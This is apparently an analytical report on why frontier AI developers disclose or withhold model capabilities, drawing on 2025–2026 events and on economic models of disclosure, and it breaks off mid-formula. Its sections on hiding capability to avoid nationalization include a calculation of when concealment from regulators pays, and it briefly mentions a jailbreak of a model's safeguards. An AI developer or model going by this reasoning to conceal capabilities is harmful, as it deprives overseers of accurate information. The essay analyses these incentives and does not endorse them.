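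Late safety reports are harder to interpret, because the developer may be hiding a result or just rushing to ship a product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation. It told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming, but a week later it had not published a model card. OpenAI had also been weeks late with its report on Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The record doesn't show whether Google wanted to keep a result from regulators.

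### Softer warnings about jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Fortune (2026) attributed part of the later backlash against AI to such warnings, and cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of US voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. By May 2026, Amodei and Altman both sounded more hopeful. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about the economic impact and had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% will grow to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, pointed out that both men's companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around $1 trillion.

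The change of tone and its timing are documented, but the link to the share offerings is an inference. Softer talk may not even help to sell shares. The developer of an AI system that replaces workers can earn part of what employers used to pay them, and Fortune noted that dramatic claims about labor may help justify high valuations. Reassurance would help an offering mainly if investors were more worried about angry voters and new laws than about the size of the market. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) mentions both the offerings and growing public hostility, and the hostility alone would have given developers a reason to soften their message.

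Altman's own explanation is that the job losses he feared had not happened. Some data supported him. The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, had found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from jobs exposed to AI stayed unemployed. In April 2026, OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* presented a study by the company's economists. Morningstar reported that they put only 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term and thought even these were more likely to change or expand than to disappear. Altman also said that the risk might still materialize.

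But the Yale researchers had first reported little disruption in October 2025, so the evidence was not new in May. OpenAI's economists also work for a company with a stake in the answer. In December 2025 four people told Wired that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left in September. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. After Cunningham left, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny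 Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. The claim that OpenAI suppressed findings depends on anonymous sources.

The two executives may also have changed their minds less than the headlines suggested. In June 2025 Altman had already said that many jobs would go away and that people would find new things to do. Amodei had made almost the same argument about the remaining 10% in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, months before his warning. Each seems to have shifted the emphasis within a view he already held, perhaps for investors, for voters or because of the data.

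Other people at the two companies kept warning about AI, so if either company had a plan to calm the public before selling shares, it did not enforce the plan well. In the same week as Altman's interview, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that AI might displace human labor on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). In September, weeks before Anthropic's registration statement, Hubinger publicly estimated the chance of human extinction. At about the same time, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote that a real loss of control over AI was "entirely possible", Axios reported.

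Altman also maintained that OpenAI had been right about the technology. He lowered his forecast of AI's effect on employment but did not change his claims about what the models could do. Even if the share offering was his motive, he was not concealing their capabilities.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, thought the change came too late to help. He wrote in June that "the damage to public trust is done" and blamed the two executives for the appeal of Senator Sanders' plan for 50% government ownership of AI companies (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Sacks opposed the plan and had his own reasons to blame the executives. If he is right, though, a developer that fears public alarm is better off not causing it than retracting its warnings later.

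## Does fear of nationalization make developers hide capability?

There is no documented case of a developer hiding a capability because it feared nationalization, and several developers voluntarily showed their models to the government. Some people in the industry do fear a takeover, however, and in 2026 the US government gave them reasons to. If Sacks is right that executives' claims about AI build support for government ownership, a developer might hide its strongest systems to keep control of them.

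### From contract pressure to ownership

Nationalization strictly means that the state takes ownership of a company. In soft nationalization, the government gains increasing control over a private company without fully owning it. In the mildest form, the government uses its contracts to demand better terms. It can go further by requiring developers to report on their models, testing the models before release, or deciding who may use them. It can also take shares, which may bring votes and board seats.

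The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will increase its control in stages and consider outright seizure only if milder measures fail or a crisis comes. It argues that soft nationalization is already under way. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for equity stakes and profit sharing. The difference matters because a government that holds 5% of a developer's shares may have less power over its models than an agency that can block a release.

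### The argument for hiding

The argument is about strategically decisive capability, which would give its holder a lasting advantage over rival companies or states. It has four steps, and each needs a premise:

1. A developer reveals such a capability, and the government wants control of it. This assumes that officials react to the capability itself, and not mainly to the company's size, its politics or its refusal to cooperate.
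2. The government takes control. This assumes that it has the power to do so and that the laboratory would still be worth having afterwards.
3. The owners and staff end up worse off. This assumes that compensation, contracts or protection would not make up for their loss of control.
4. Foreseeing this, the developer understates what it has. This assumes that officials are unlikely to find out, and that hiding costs less than the risk it removes.

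### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Before 2026, Anthropic had made Claude available on classified government systems but did not allow the government to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted these limits removed, and in February 2026 it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard writes that it is unclear how the law could have applied to a dispute over terms of service.

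The Pentagon excluded Anthropic instead of compelling it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws and ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. In March, Dean Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, said in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that under a complete ban, NVIDIA could not sell Anthropic chips, and Amazon could neither sell it cloud services nor invest in it. Ball did not think the government had the power to impose one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment.

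Courts have ruled differently on the two labels. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She also blocked Hegseth's order to contractors and Trump's ban on government use. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorized military work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*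 (2026).

The dispute shows that the government will threaten to compel a developer when it wants a model on its own terms. But the government punished Anthropic for refusing certain uses, not for having a powerful model. OpenAI, which also had some of the strongest models in the world, got a contract. A developer that wanted to avoid Anthropic's treatment would have had more reason to hide its objections than its capabilities.

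### The order of June 12

Anthropic's next conflict with the government was more directly about capability. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer. It restored them on July 1.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud division had alerted officials to the problem.

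The Cairo Review argues that when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the model did not seriously alarm officials and that the order continued their feud with Anthropic. If so, hiding the model's hacking skill would not have helped Anthropic much.

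OpenAI's experience two weeks later is better evidence that capability itself attracts government control. According to RANE (2026), the company confirmed on June 26 that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to users vetted by officials. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, yet it also lost some control over a release. It objected to making such a process permanent. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what would make officials comfortable with broadly releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

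A developer that kept a model internal might still have faced an order like the one of June 12, because that order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. To avoid such an order, a developer would have to keep officials from learning that the model existed or how capable it was.

### Equity stakes and a 50% stock tax

Senator Sanders announced his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 2, 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. A public fund would receive the shares, giving Americans dividends, votes and board representation. According to Ma, Sanders also wanted the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans.

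Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. His administration already held stakes in about 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg cites.

Altman first privately pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to a report by the news site NOTUS that Ma cites. By July 2026 he was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their equity, Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out".

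Altman's proposal is evidence against the theory that developers hide from the state, since he invited the state to take a stake. But he may have hoped that a small stake would prevent a larger one. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $48 billion and a 50% stake about $480 billion. A developer who strongly feared nationalization might offer the smaller stake to avoid losing the larger one.

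Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, said in June that he had spent six months telling other technology leaders that the government would nationalize them. Wilkins describes similar fears in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Karp urged companies to be "more disciplined" in what they said publicly. Lichtenberg reports that Karp was complaining about companies that lay off workers for other reasons and credit AI, so he wanted them to stop exaggerating what AI can do rather than hide it.

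Sacks opposed Sanders' plan because he thought government ownership would speed up a merger of corporate and state power. He warned that officials could use a government AI to control what people read and believe. A government that owned a developer could also tell the public less about its models, even though it would know more about them itself.

### What makes a takeover more likely?

Some people use developers' warnings to argue for seizure. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take AI companies without compensation. He calls the technology a weapon of mass destruction and cites Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction. According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence. A law like that could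 give a developer a direct reason to understate how close it was to superintelligence.

Sanders' tax works differently because it applies to the largest companies, whatever their models can do. A developer could escape it by staying small but not by hiding a single model. Hiding a model would reduce the tax only if it also led investors to value the company less, and the owners would bear that loss.

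Commercial weakness could also lead to government ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. jhallard imagines a milder route, in which the government rescues a struggling developer with loan guarantees in return for board seats. A developer that hides its best model gives up revenue, which makes such a rescue more likely.

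A developer that withholds a model could lose a lot of revenue. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers have only a few months after a release to earn back what a model cost, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Fear of government control is therefore less likely to make developers keep a model completely secret than to strengthen their incentive to report low scores on dangerous skills.

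The lack of clear rules makes hiding capability harder to plan. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's policy as a series of interventions in particular companies, without stated rules. A developer can't aim to score just below a threshold if nobody knows where the threshold is, so good relations with officials may help it more than a low score would.

### Does early disclosure buy protection?

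Developers have voluntarily given the government a lot of information. According to The Cairo Review, Google, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, evaluate their models. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, and the National Security Agency then reportedly asked them to pause that research.

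These companies may have preferred partnership to confrontation. Cooperation has brought some influence. In August, the administration completed a framework for testing advanced models under Trump's June executive order. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, a source told Fortune (2026). Smaller developers worried that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

Cooperation did not prevent intervention, though. Anthropic, the US government and other testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the government still ordered the suspension. Being useful to one part of the government also did not protect Anthropic from another. In early June, according to reports that The Cairo Review cites, the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. At the time, the Pentagon, which the NSA is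 part of, was trying to remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

Nobody can tell how the government would have treated Anthropic if it had cooperated less. The two models were available again within three weeks, and the earlier testing may have helped. But a developer could reasonably conclude that disclosing early gets the government to listen and brings little other benefit.

If the government started choosing which AI companies to support, developers could disclose their capabilities as often as before but less honestly. The R Street Institute warns that government co-ownership would require officials to make such choices. jhallard expects developers to respond by improving what officials can measure, such as benchmark scores and compliance checklists, at the expense of less visible research. Developers would then have reason to exaggerate their capabilities to the government.

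### The risk of getting caught

Hiding a capability might provoke the takeover it was meant to prevent. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push the US government toward much tighter control, and one is a major advance that regulators learn about too late or cannot evaluate for themselves. Officials who discovered a hidden system would also wonder what else the company was hiding.

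A simple calculation shows how much depends on detection. Let *s* be the chance of a takeover if a developer reveals a capability, *c* the chance if officials catch it hiding one, and *d* the chance that they catch it. If a capability that stays hidden brings no takeover, hiding reduces the risk only when

*d* × *c* < *s*

Suppose a developer faces a 10% risk of nationalization if it is open about its AI's capabilities and a 40% risk if it is caught hiding them. Hiding then lowers the risk only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. If discovery would make nationalization certain, that chance must be below 10%. The real limit is lower because hiding would also lose the developer revenue, which this calculation leaves out.

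No frontier developer has tested how severely the government would respond. The reports about Amazon and Fable 5 suggest that officials can learn about a model from a company's business partners as well as its staff.

### Would a seized laboratory keep working?

A government has less reason to seize a laboratory that would fall apart afterwards, and jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that today's companies probably would. Much of their technical knowledge is held by a few researchers who have never written it all down. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so these researchers can move to a rival, and many are rich enough to give up their shares.

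The essay describes an imagined conflict between the government and an AI company. The government first obtains an existing model, but within months better ones are available elsewhere. It then demands a new version without the built-in refusals and gets it after twice the usual time. Three or four senior researchers resign, and others have to take over systems they don't fully understand. Investors and customers grow nervous. In the end, the government controls a company that no longer builds the best models.

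No government has tried this on a frontier developer, so it remains a thought experiment, but Meta's experience offers some indirect support. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet by early 2026 it had not caught up with the best American developers. If even a willing and wealthy company struggles to assemble a first-rate team, a government would probably struggle to hold one together by force. Owners who expect officials to understand this have less to fear from showing what their AI can do.

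That protection may not last, because, as jhallard points out, developers are trying to automate their own research. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If it came to depend on 15 executives and a large number of AI systems, the government could manage it much like a defense contractor. A developer that feared nationalization would have a special reason to hide AI that can do AI research, since such AI would make the company both more valuable and easier to take over.

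Anthropic instead drew attention to what its AI might do. In June 2026, the week that Sanders announced his bill and Trump talked about taking stakes, it warned publicly that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. It later told investors that its business depended on using AI to build better AI. Either it did not expect a takeover or it thought the benefits of speaking outweighed the risk.

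### Other reasons for silence

Developers keep strong models to themselves for many reasons. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes systems well ahead of public products that stay inside companies. One example is an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad months before its planned release. OpenAI had announced the result, so it was not hiding the capability even though it withheld the model.

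Safety testing, scarce computing power and fear of copying could each explain such a delay. To attribute it to fear of nationalization, outsiders would need internal messages or testimony from someone involved in the decision, and none have come to light. Their absence is only weak evidence that no company has hidden capability for this reason, because successful concealment would leave little to find and the threat of a takeover became concrete only in 2026.

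## If silence looks bad, why do developers not reveal everything?

Investors know that companies like to publish good results, so they have reason to suspect that a developer that publishes nothing has weak ones. In a simple economic model, this suspicion makes almost every developer disclose its results, even if they are weak. Economists call this unraveling. Real companies disclose much less than the model predicts, partly because its assumptions often don't hold in practice.

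### The unraveling result

Suppose investors are the only audience. Each developer has a capability between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and investors pay a price equal to their best estimate of it. A developer can prove its capability for free or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

If every developer stayed silent, investors would value each one at the average, 50. The best developer, worth 100, would gain 50 by proving what its AI can do, so it speaks first. That slightly lowers the average value of the developers still silent, which gives the next best a reason to speak too.

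Suppose every developer above some level *T* has disclosed. The silent ones lie between 0 and *T*, so investors value each at *T*/2. The developer at *T* would be valued at *T* if it disclosed, which is more than *T*/2 unless *T* is zero. Disclosure therefore continues until only the worst developer is silent, and investors correctly value it at zero.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the logic with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller says that it holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The argument holds even for a monopolist with no repeat customers, which matters for AI because few companies sell frontier models. It also implies that when proving a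 claim takes no money or effort, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can show or hide pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes the salesman withholds only very unfavorable data, so the salesman does best to show everything.

### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, *c*. It might be the expense of producing and verifying the evidence, or a proprietary cost, which is the loss a discloser suffers when rivals or authorities use what it revealed.

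A developer with capability *x* now keeps *x* − *c* if it discloses. At the threshold *T*, a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*

If disclosure costs 10, every developer worth less than 20 stays silent, and investors value each of them at 10. A developer worth 15 would keep only 5 after paying to disclose, so it stays silent and gets 10. A developer worth 30 would keep 20, so it discloses. If the cost reaches 50, nobody discloses.

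Investors now treat silence as bad news, but not as the worst possible news, because some silent developers are merely not good enough to make disclosure worthwhile. Very weak developers benefit from staying silent too, since investors can't tell the two groups apart.

Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that companies as a group lose from costly disclosure. Disclosure changes which developers get a high price, but the average price is 50 either way. When disclosure costs 10, four-fifths of developers pay for it, so the average developer ends up 8 points worse off than if all of them had stayed silent. Before it learns how good its model is, a developer would therefore like to commit to never disclosing. Without a binding commitment, it will disclose when the model turns out well.

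For an AI developer, the cost of disclosure could include computing power for careful tests, staff time and access for outside evaluators. These expenses are small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, so on their own they would keep only developers with very weak results from disclosing them. The losses from copying or regulation could be much larger.

### When the developer may have no evidence

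Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. A proprietary cost can't explain this. In his model, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information to disclose. A manager with none must stay silent and can't prove having none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look the same.

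Suppose there is an even chance that a developer has evidence of its capability. Let *y* be the price that investors put on silence. A developer with evidence discloses if its capability is above *y* and hides if it is below. There are then two groups of silent developers:

- Half of all developers have no evidence, and their average capability is 50.
- A further ½ × *y*/100 have evidence and hide it, and their average capability is *y*/2.

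The price of silence is the average over both groups:

*y* = [½ × 50 + ½ × (*y*/100) × (*y*/2)] / [½ + ½ × (*y*/100)]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

50 − *y* = *y*²/200, or *y*² + 200*y* − 10,000 = 0

The positive solution is *y* = 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41.4. Developers with evidence of a capability below about 41 therefore hide it. About 71% of developers are silent, and roughly three in ten of these are hiding evidence.

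Jiang's *Module 4* (2025) presents the general form, in which *p* is the chance that a manager has no information. As *p* falls, investors become more suspicious and managers disclose more. But even a little doubt about whether managers have information lets them withhold a lot. The same calculation puts the threshold at 24 if investors are 90% sure that a developer has evidence, and at about 9 if they are 99% sure.

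Outside news can also prompt a company to disclose what it had withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news on their own. Managers who had withheld a mediocre result may then publish it to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. An AI developer might likewise publish its own score after an outside tester reports that its model is weak, and investors could then infer that it had been withholding that score.

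Smith suggests how to choose between the two explanations. If managers clearly have the information, a cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for silence. If verifiable results arrive at unpredictable times, as they do from drug trials, outsiders' doubt about whether the results exist may be enough to explain it. Both situations occur in AI. OpenAI certainly knew the size of GPT-4 when it left that out of its technical report, so a cost must explain the omission. But outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has run a particular test of dangerous skills.

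### Can investors check the evidence?

Unraveling requires proof, and Grossman distinguishes claims that a third party can easily check from claims that nobody can. A diamond's weight is easy to check, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is not, partly because "best" is too vague. A developer's claim that its model is the most capable in the world has the same problem. A mathematical proof is more like the diamond's weight, and a benchmark score for an unreleased model is somewhere in between.

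Grossman considers warranties as a way to reveal qualities that are hard to verify. Buyers can't easily judge how well a manufacturer has built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals doubts about the car. An AI developer could similarly refund customers for failed tasks. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the seller's product. An AI system's failures also depend on the customer's instructions, tools and choice of tasks, so even a strong developer might refuse to offer a full guarantee.

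Investors may also be able to verify a fact without knowing what it is worth. Dutta and Trueman (2002) study managers who can prove facts but not their implications for the company's value, so they can't be sure how investors will interpret them. An AI developer has this problem when its model proves a famous theorem. Mathematicians can confirm the proof, but it is little evidence of how much customers will pay for the model. A developer has less reason to publish if it expects investors to be indifferent or to worry about the cost of computing.

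### Which tests did the developer run?

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." That statement is much harder to verify for AI, because nobody outside a developer has a full list of the tests its staff ran, the settings they tried or the runs they discarded.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* pieces of data. The seller shows the *k* most favorable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This resembles a model launch, where a developer has room for a few benchmarks and readers have little patience for more.

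For example, suppose a developer runs 20 tests, each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the developer publishes the best five. Those five will average about 86, while all 20 will average about 50. Readers can correct for the selection if they know there were 20 tests, but they will be badly misled if they think there were only five. Investors could therefore learn a good deal from a list of the tests a developer ran, even without the scores.

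Standard benchmarks partly solve this problem. When every major competitor reports a score on the same well-known test, investors can be fairly sure that a developer which leaves it out has run it and disliked the result. They can be less sure if the test is new, expensive or used by only a few companies. Their suspicion can also grow in the months after a launch, as it becomes harder to believe that the developer still hasn't run a cheap and popular test.

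In the uncertain-evidence model, chance determines whether evidence exists, but AI developers choose their own tests and can skip one that might go badly. Investors who understand this should be suspicious when a developer hasn't run a test, as well as when it hasn't published a score.

### Do audiences agree on what is good news?

With a single audience, silence would still unravel even if great capability were sometimes unwelcome. Grossman ranks products by what buyers would pay for them, and AI investors could do the same. If they thought a very strong hacking model would prompt an order like the one that suspended Claude Fable 5, they would count a very high hacking score as bad news. Developers with lower scores would then have a reason to publish them.

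Unraveling can fail when two audiences rank the same result differently. Investors may take silence about a hacking test to mean a low score, while a regulator takes it to mean a high one. The trouble a high score would cause with the regulator then acts like the cost *c*. A competitor who hears the same news can add to that cost, as Ding shows for safety warnings.

Reporting good news can make the sender look bad. Harbaugh and To (2005) study cases in which the audience has some information of its own about the sender. Among senders with good news, the weakest has the most to gain from reporting it, so the report can suggest that the sender has nothing better to offer. They test the idea by looking at when academics use titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course documents. A leading AI developer might likewise leave out a pass on an easy test that mediocre models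 also pass. The problem shrinks if a third party publishes the results or a rule requires every developer to do so, because the developer then no longer looks eager to report them.

The models with a cost or with uncertain evidence both predict that the weaker developers stay silent. This explains a missing benchmark score well, but not why a leading company would hide a breakthrough. Hiding one makes sense only if the most capable developers have the most to lose from disclosure.

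### Evidence from markets and laboratories

Companies outside AI often withhold information they plainly have. Smith lists several cases from accounting research. Companies frequently redact parts of the contracts they must include in SEC filings. Managers report combined results for business units that their internal accounts show separately. On conference calls with investors, they sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and dates. Researchers usually attribute such silence to proprietary costs, but managers may also be protecting themselves from criticism.

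Consumer markets show similar gaps. In the research that Erlei and colleagues review, makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutrition information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy foods often don't. When the law requires labels for everyone, demand shifts. It would shift much less if shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled food. Diners also move toward cleaner restaurants once hygiene grades are easy to see.

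Companies also publish some bad news that, according to the models, they should hide. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often managers issue unfavorable forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for candor, or fear that investors will sue if bad news comes out late. Both motives could apply to AI developers, especially publicly traded ones.

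Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested unraveling in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it, but players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Hiding worked because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least until they got repeated feedback. Investors in AI get little feedback of this kind, because a score that a developer withholds may never come out.

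AI developers don't seem to be unraveling toward full disclosure either. Unraveling would have raised the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but that score fell in 2025. This is only a rough test of the theory, since the index covers much more than capability. Investors may also have seen private demonstrations, in which case they learn little from a developer's public silence.

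### An experiment with hidden AI quality

Erlei and colleagues' experiment, in which people chose between their own judgment and an AI system's, also tests how well buyers cope with hidden quality. The researchers recruited 330 people online and paid them for correct answers. Each person made ten decisions in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine.

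The experiment offered participants ten simulated systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw each system's accuracy in testing. The accuracy figure was true but incomplete, because a third of the lemons had high test accuracy and poor underlying data. One further group, with nine lemons, saw both accuracy and data quality.

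People who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates improved little over the 30 rounds. Across the groups that saw names alone or accuracy ratings, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons and 33% when there were nine. Even 33% was too much, because with nine lemons a system picked at random would be right less than a quarter of the time, while earlier studies suggest that people working alone get 50% to 60% of such decisions right.

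Compared with names alone, accuracy ratings added about 1.2 correct answers in ten with three lemons and 0.8 with six. With nine lemons there was no clear gain. In that market, one good system and three lemons had high accuracy ratings, so someone who trusted the rating would pick a lemon three times out of four. Showing data quality as well added about three correct answers in ten, although that group had only 30 people.

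A seller whose product scores well in tests and poorly in use would therefore do best to publish the score and say nothing about the data. Sellers in the experiment had no such choice, because the researchers decided what buyers saw. No participant had to compare a silent seller with one that had disclosed, so the experiment does not measure how harshly buyers judge silence. But buyers can't discount silence by the right amount if they misjudge how common bad products are, and these participants misjudged it even after 30 rounds. Professional investors have more money at stake and can hire experts, so they are probably harder to fool than people recruited online.

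## What changes when a rival hears the same announcement?

Rivals read a developer's announcements as closely as investors do. An announcement may lead rivals to work harder or to give up, and the developer has to weigh that against what it gains from investors. This helps explain why even strong developers sometimes stay silent.

### Raising money in front of competitors

*Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) studies a company that wants to prove what it knows but can do so only by revealing something its competitors can use. In a 1980 version of the paper, the company sells new shares to pay for an innovation it cannot fully describe to investors.

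For example, suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, investors think it is worth $10 billion, and it needs to raise $5 billion. At the investors' price, the new shareholders get a third of the company. The company is then actually worth $25 billion, so the original owners' two-thirds are worth about $16.7 billion. If the developer could prove its true value, the owners would keep four-fifths, worth $20 billion. They gain from revealing a method that proves this value as long as rivals' use of it costs the company less than about $3.3 billion. A developer that can brief investors under a confidentiality agreement mostly avoids this trade-off.

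A rival can also do harm without copying anything. In 1990 the accounting researcher Alfred Wagenhofer studied a company whose disclosures inform both investors and an opponent, which may respond in a way that costs the company money. Suppose developers' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A rival launches a competing product if it expects a developer's capability to be at least 70, which reduces the developer's value by 50. If a developer at 80 discloses its capability, its value falls from 80 to 30.

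If investors value silence at 40, developers split into four groups:

- Those below 40 stay silent because investors would pay less for the truth.
- Those between 40 and 70 disclose, since the rival ignores them.
- Those between 70 and 90 stay silent to avoid the rival's response.
- Those above 90 disclose, because they are worth more than 40 even after the rival responds.

The average capability of the silent developers is (40 × 20 + 20 × 80) / 60 = 40, so investors price silence correctly, and silence does not provoke the rival. In this model, unlike the simpler disclosure models, some of the strongest developers stay silent along with the weakest.

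Wagenhofer also found that full disclosure is always a possible outcome. If investors value every silent developer at zero, even a developer at 70 prefers to disclose and keep 20. Whether a developer discloses can therefore depend on how investors interpret silence.

### Discouraging a rival or encouraging it

News of a breakthrough can discourage a rival that concludes it has lost the race. It can also encourage a rival by showing that the goal is achievable or that the race is close.

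*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two companies that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Doubling a company's effort doubles its chance of a breakthrough at any moment but quadruples the cost. A company can prove that it has made the first breakthrough without giving away the technology, much as SpaceX demonstrates its rockets by launching them.

In Kocourek's model of a patent race, a company that has not made its first breakthrough slows down when it learns that its rival has, because it is now less likely to win. A company that has already made its own speeds up, because the race is close. Kocourek measures research difficulty on a scale that rises with the cost of effort and with impatience, and falls with the value of the patent. When each company can see the other's progress and the difficulty is 0.2, his equations imply that a rival's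 first breakthrough makes a company without one cut its effort by 29% and a company with one raise its effort by 36%.

A company should announce a breakthrough only if it expects its rival to be behind and to stay behind. Kocourek finds that a company with a breakthrough announces it immediately when research is so hard that a company working alone could expect to earn less than 26.3% of the patent's value. If a company working alone could expect more than 34.8%, neither company announces, because the rival will probably catch up soon and then work harder. Between these levels, each company would like the other to announce first.

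Frontier AI looks more like the easy case. Anthropic expected many companies to match its strongest model within a year, which is too short a lead to make a well-funded rival give up. No patent ends the race either, so a developer that loses one round can still compete in the next.

Kocourek leaves out the possibility that an announcement shows rivals that a problem has a solution. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, include it. Their two companies do not know whether the first stage of a project is possible at all, and they grow more pessimistic as time passes without success. If each company discloses any success immediately, the chance that the stage is possible after time *t* without news is

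*a* × e^(−2*Ht*) / [*a* × e^(−2*Ht*) + 1 − *a*]

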